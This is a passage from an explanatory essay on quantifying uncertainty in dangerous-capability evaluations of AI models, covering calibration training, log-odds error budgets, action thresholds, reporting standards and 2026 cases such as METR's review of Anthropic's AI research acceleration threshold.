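The best evidence for training comes from the same tournament, because the organisers assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training:

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
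| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

The training taught people to check how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and beware of overconfidence. They also took tests and saw how well their confidence matched their accuracy. An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the effect lasted the whole forecasting year.

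This training is easy enough for any developer to try, but it removed only about 2 points of overconfidence, on questions with a few listed answers. It may not fix ranges that need to be twice as wide. Han and Budescu say that training people out of miscalibration has mostly proved difficult, with some successes. Moore and colleagues cite older experiments with far more practice, up to 22 hour-long sessions, but the benefits faded and did not carry over well to other kinds of question.

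### Asking a different question

Overprecision may come partly from asking people for a single range. Haran, Moore and Morewedge proposed in 2010 that people should instead spread their probability over a set of ranges covering every possible value, which makes them consider values they would otherwise ignore. Moore and colleagues used the same approach in the tournament, where volunteers had to give a probability for every possible answer. They say it has produced better-calibrated judgements elsewhere.

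This format doesn't eliminate overconfidence. The American and European surveys of economists have both used it for decades, and the American economists were still 53% confident but right 23% of the time. A commenter on *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a blog post, takes the research to show that no mathematical fix works consistently but that some psychological ones might help a lot. The commenter cites a 2004 paper by Winman, Hansson and Juslin on having people evaluate a range instead of producing one.

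An evaluator can do this with almost no effort by asking experts for a 90% range and for the probability that a re-test will score above 40%, 50% and 60%. The evaluator can also check these answers against each other before anybody runs the re-test. A 90% range of 25% to 45% should leave about a 5% chance of a score above 45%, so if an expert gives that range but also gives a 10% chance of a score above 50%, the range is too narrow.

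## Deciding and reporting against a threshold

A developer deciding whether to add safeguards needs a single figure for the chance that its model is above the danger threshold. That figure has to account for both the errors the developer can measure and those that someone has only estimated. One way to combine them is an *error budget*, which lists the size of each source of error and adds up the sizes.

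### An error budget for the 40-task test

Suppose the 40 tasks are independent, the model attempts each one eight times, and its average score is 30%. The developer wants to know what success rate a capable attacker could get on tasks of this kind, and whether that rate is above 50%.

Percentage points are awkward here, because adding up enough errors takes the range below 0% or above 100%. The developer can avoid this by working in log-odds:

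log-odds of *p* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Any number on this scale converts back to a rate between 0% and 100%. Dividing a small error in points by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 at a 30% score, converts it to log-odds.

| Source of error | Size in log-odds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks, and noise between runs | 0.24 (5.1 points) | Calculated from the results |
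| Prompt wording | 0.24 (5 points) | Measurable by trying several wordings |
| Gain from better elicitation | Mean 0.4, standard deviation 0.4 | Judgement |

With the first row alone, the 95% interval is −0.85 ± 1.96 × 0.24, or 21% to 41%. It excludes the danger threshold comfortably.

The full budget widens the range and also shifts it upward, because the expected gain raises the central estimate to log-odds of −0.45, or 39%. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, their combined standard deviation is √(0.24² + 0.24² + 0.4²), or 0.52. The 95% interval then runs from about 19% to 64%, and there is about a 20% chance that the true rate is above 50%.

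The bell curve fits the elicitation gain poorly because it gives a one in six chance that the gain is negative, which is impossible. An exponential distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has no negative values. Using it gives an interval of about 21% to 68% and a 17% chance of being over the threshold, so the choice of curve does not change the result much.

The size of the gain matters much more. The judged row supplies 58% of the variance and all of the upward shift. Some past results suggest a plausible size. METR's 2024 improvements to GPT-4 were worth about 0.36 in log-odds, and the larger token budget and specialised scaffold in the AgentXploit study were together worth 0.85. Here is the same budget with other assumptions about the gain:

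| Mean gain | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Chance above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18% to 45% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 19% to 53% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 19% to 64% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 10% to 78% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 25% to 73% | 46% |

So two evaluators who agree on every test result could still disagree about the risk, with one putting it at 5% and the other at 46%. The developer should publish this table, or something like it, so that readers who disagree about the gain can find the row that fits their own estimate.

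The budget also shows where to spend money. Writing 360 more tasks would lower the 20% chance only to about 17%. A serious attempt at better elicitation could lower it far more. If the score stayed at 30%, and the developer could then defend a remaining gain of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance would fall to about 3%. The attempt might also raise the score, and finding out whether it does is the reason to make it.

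### How likely is likely enough?

Is a 20% chance of danger high enough to act on? That depends on what each mistake costs. A false alarm costs the developer unnecessary safeguards, delay and some annoyed customers. A missed danger could cost lives, and other people bear most of that cost. Acting has the lower expected cost when

chance of danger > false-alarm cost ÷ (false-alarm cost + missed-danger cost).

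In the minimax regret example, unnecessary safeguards cost $10 million and a missed danger costs $1 billion. With those costs, the developer should add safeguards once the probability of danger reaches about 1%. At 20%, releasing the model without safeguards has an expected cost of $200 million, while adding them has an expected waste of $8 million. If safeguards prevented only half the harm, the probability needed to justify them would rise to about 2%, so the developer should still add them at 20%.

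Acting at 1% is another form of safety margin. For the middle row of the table, assuming errors of the same size, the developer could release the model without extra safeguards only if it scored about 16% or less.

The usual 95% interval also implies an action level. A developer that adds safeguards whenever the top of the interval reaches the threshold is acting on a 2.5% probability that the true value is at least that high. This is the right policy if a missed danger is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be sensible for some hacking skills and much too low for a pandemic pathogen, but nobody chose it for either, because statisticians settled on 95% for other reasons.

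Who sets the action level also matters. If the developer would pay only $20 million of the $1 billion itself, its own costs would justify acting only above a probability of 33%, so it would release the model at 20%. This is a good reason for evaluators to report the probability and for someone accountable to the public to set the action level.

### Four reports on the same test

The four camps would write quite different reports about this model. For conformal prediction, suppose again that the developer has a record of nine earlier models, whose largest gain between release and a later re-test was 15 points.

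| View | What it reports | Safeguards if the action level is 1%? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling statistics | 21% to 41%, or 18% to 45% with the prompt error | No |
| Conformal prediction | 90% upper limit of 45% on a re-test | Yes, because the record is too short |
| Scored forecast | 90% range of 19% to 64% for a re-test, and a 24% chance of a score above 50% | Yes |
| Bounds and assumptions | At least 22%; below 50% only if elicitation adds little | Yes, unless the developer can defend that assumption |

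The forecaster's 24% is higher than the 20% in the budget because the forecast includes the noise in a re-test on 40 new tasks with a new prompt.

The conformal limit is below the threshold, but a 90% limit leaves up to a 10% chance of a value above it. Supporting an action level of 1% would take a record of 99 re-tested models. Advocates of bounds start from the top of the sampling interval, 41%, and calculate how much elicitation gain would raise it to the threshold. The required gain is 0.38 in log-odds, about the same as METR's gain with GPT-4. Clearing the model would therefore mean assuming that better elicitation adds less than this, and METR's result already casts doubt on that assumption.

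If a missed danger is only three times as bad as a false alarm, the action level is 25%, and the forecaster and the conformal analyst would both release the model. The bounds camp still wouldn't, because they dispute that anyone knows the probability, and treating a missed danger as less serious doesn't address that objection.

### A threshold at twice the pace

A real decision of this kind came up in November 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to meet it is for capabilities to improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace. The baseline includes the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial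 part of this doubling of the pace, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. An expected doubling counts even if Anthropic hasn't yet observed it.

METR spent from August to October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR first estimated the change in slope on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of benchmark performance, and found an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Varying the method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR then made a separate, broader judgement that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and added that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

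The last range has no nominal level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labels it a "CI", but it isn't one in any statistical sense. If METR meant an 80% range, it was more uncertain than if it meant a 95% range, and nobody could score the range later without knowing which. Still, METR was right to publish this judgement beside the calculated confidence interval, because that interval leaves out some of the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Its lower end is 1.5, well above the 1.1 that an alternative method gave.

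The estimate also depends on the choice of data and curve. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system cards had earlier put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more and then at about 1.7, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when it included recent internal models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum contributor dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits quite well. By that fit, the pace has increased but hasn't doubled. METR noted that overfitting to benchmarks, or Anthropic's relatively slow growth in earlier years, could have inflated its figure.

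Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR estimated that AI might be responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

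Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the public version that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The post roughly estimates what a doubling would require. Because progress depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and researchers. If the two matter equally, researchers' effective labour would have to grow by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy ideas would run out sooner. Some Anthropic staff had put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence, since Cotra calls the ten very uncertain and the 12 comes from informal Slack polls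 to which METR gave little weight.

If an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9 is treated as a probability statement, the chance that the pace has doubled is roughly 40% to 55%, depending on how one handles the interval's lopsided shape. The policy's baseline may be faster than METR's, which would lower that chance. But even at 40%, a developer should act if it thinks missing a crossed threshold is at least one and a half times as bad as declaring the crossing early. Whether the best estimate is 1.9 or 2.1 hardly affects the decision.

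Reporting only which side of a threshold such an estimate falls on can hide how close it is. Anthropic's August risk report said that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Anthropic's statement was true, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

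On 2 November, in a prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold and admitted that it had noticed a previous acceleration only afterwards. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus again and declared the threshold met. It based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

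The two statements are compatible, because the card was about one model and the prospectus was about where the company's research was heading. Anthropic had switched to the equivalent of the last of the four targets in the 40-task test, a later outcome. This is defensible for a safety decision, since benchmark trends show faster research only after it has happened. But Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Without those details, nobody can check the forecast or tell whether a company had good reasons for declaring the threshold met.

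Acting early also required fairly little of Anthropic. The policy commits the company to recording critical development work, using AI to look for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or AI systems, and publishing externally reviewed risk reports. It does not commit the company to stop development. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but declines to follow them alone. A threshold that triggered a halt would make false alarms much more disruptive and give developers a much stronger motive to report 1.97 as "less than 2".

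### What a report should contain

The most detailed checklist for publishing these results is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests for chemical and biological risks. Its 28 criteria include:

- which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out;
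- the elicitation methods, in enough detail to judge them;
- measures of uncertainty and the number of runs;
- results under alternative test conditions;
- what would falsify the developer's conclusion, and whether it committed to those conditions in advance;
- predictions of near-term performance, and any notable disagreements over the results.

If details would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent body that can vouch for them in the report. They stress that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could report its uncertainty clearly, with an exact count of runs, and still have an interval that reflects only how much results would vary if the same tasks were rerun.

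In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard did, and were among the most detailed of their time. None gave full details of elicitation, so the largest term in the error budget was also the hardest for readers to check. None stated concretely what would falsify its conclusions. On SecureBio's virology test, only Google labelled its confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that the other two included.

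One of their examples involves an error that no interval would have revealed. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct choice per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio later tested both models on its harder version, in which the model must select every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have stopped separating the two models.

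A falsification condition can be simple. For the 40-task test, the developer could write that it will withdraw its safety claim if an outside team, with a stated token budget, scores above 50% within six months.

European rules come closer to requiring an error budget. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk and apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Signatories also report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. The Code sets no confidence level and no probability at which to act, so a signatory can still choose a small margin and defend it with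 a qualitative argument.

NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluation, first published in draft in January 2026 as *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is voluntary too. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, and advises evaluators to quantify statistical uncertainty and qualify their claims. This helps with the first two rows of the budget. The third row is a forecast of what other people will be able to do with the model, and better benchmark practice can narrow its uncertainty but not eliminate it.

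### Error bars of one standard error

Even a correctly calculated standard error can mislead readers on a chart. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, complains that AI companies commonly draw error bars of one standard error in each direction. Such a bar has about 68% coverage, but readers tend to treat it as nearly certain. Arawjo wants 95% intervals instead, with a label on every bar. METR's time horizon chart was the only example Arawjo had seen that already did this.

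Anthropic labelled some recent error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" but gave no confidence level. If that means resampling the attempts at each problem, the bars reflect only the noise between reruns. For the 40-task test, a bar of one standard error computed that way would run from 28% to 32%. The full error budget gave 19% to 64% for the same score.

Readers still need standard errors to combine results or build their own budget, and Arawjo agrees that developers should report them. 95% bars can mislead people who use them to compare two models. If two such bars just touch, the difference is already significant at about the 0.6% level, so a reader who waits for a clear gap will overlook real differences. A comparison with a fixed danger line doesn't have this problem, because the line has no error bar. Arawjo also proposes bars that fade out beyond the 95% limits,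 through 99% and 99.9%, so that readers don't treat the end of the bar as a sharp cutoff. A developer with an action level of 1% would use the faded part.

### System cards in late 2026

In their latest system cards, developers mostly state the uncertainty in their threshold decisions in words. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The amount of uncertainty may not affect the decision much, since the generally available version keeps its predecessor's biological safeguards either way. For hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin, explicitly accepting that its filters would block some harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

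OpenAI acted on uncertainty in a similar way in August, when it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattack. Google DeepMind has published accuracy plus or minus a standard error for a mathematics system, according to Arawjo, but an error bar on a mathematics score does not give the probability that a system has crossed a dangerous capability threshold.

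Outside checks help, but less so when they rely on the developer's own data. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR ran few tests of its own and had ten business days of access to do so. Anthropic describes the findings as consistent with its own assessment. Because both assessments draw on the same 212 scores, they would share any error in them, so their agreement adds less evidence than a fresh set of tests would.

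A correct conclusion can also rest on poor evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. But METR relied partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The staff survey that Anthropic cited was small and coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which makes the same hidden assumption as counting a broken test run as a failure.

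METR (2026) wrote in September that it was uncertain but thought it "unlikely" that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 30%. A developer that acts when the probability reaches 17% would act on the second reading but not on the first.
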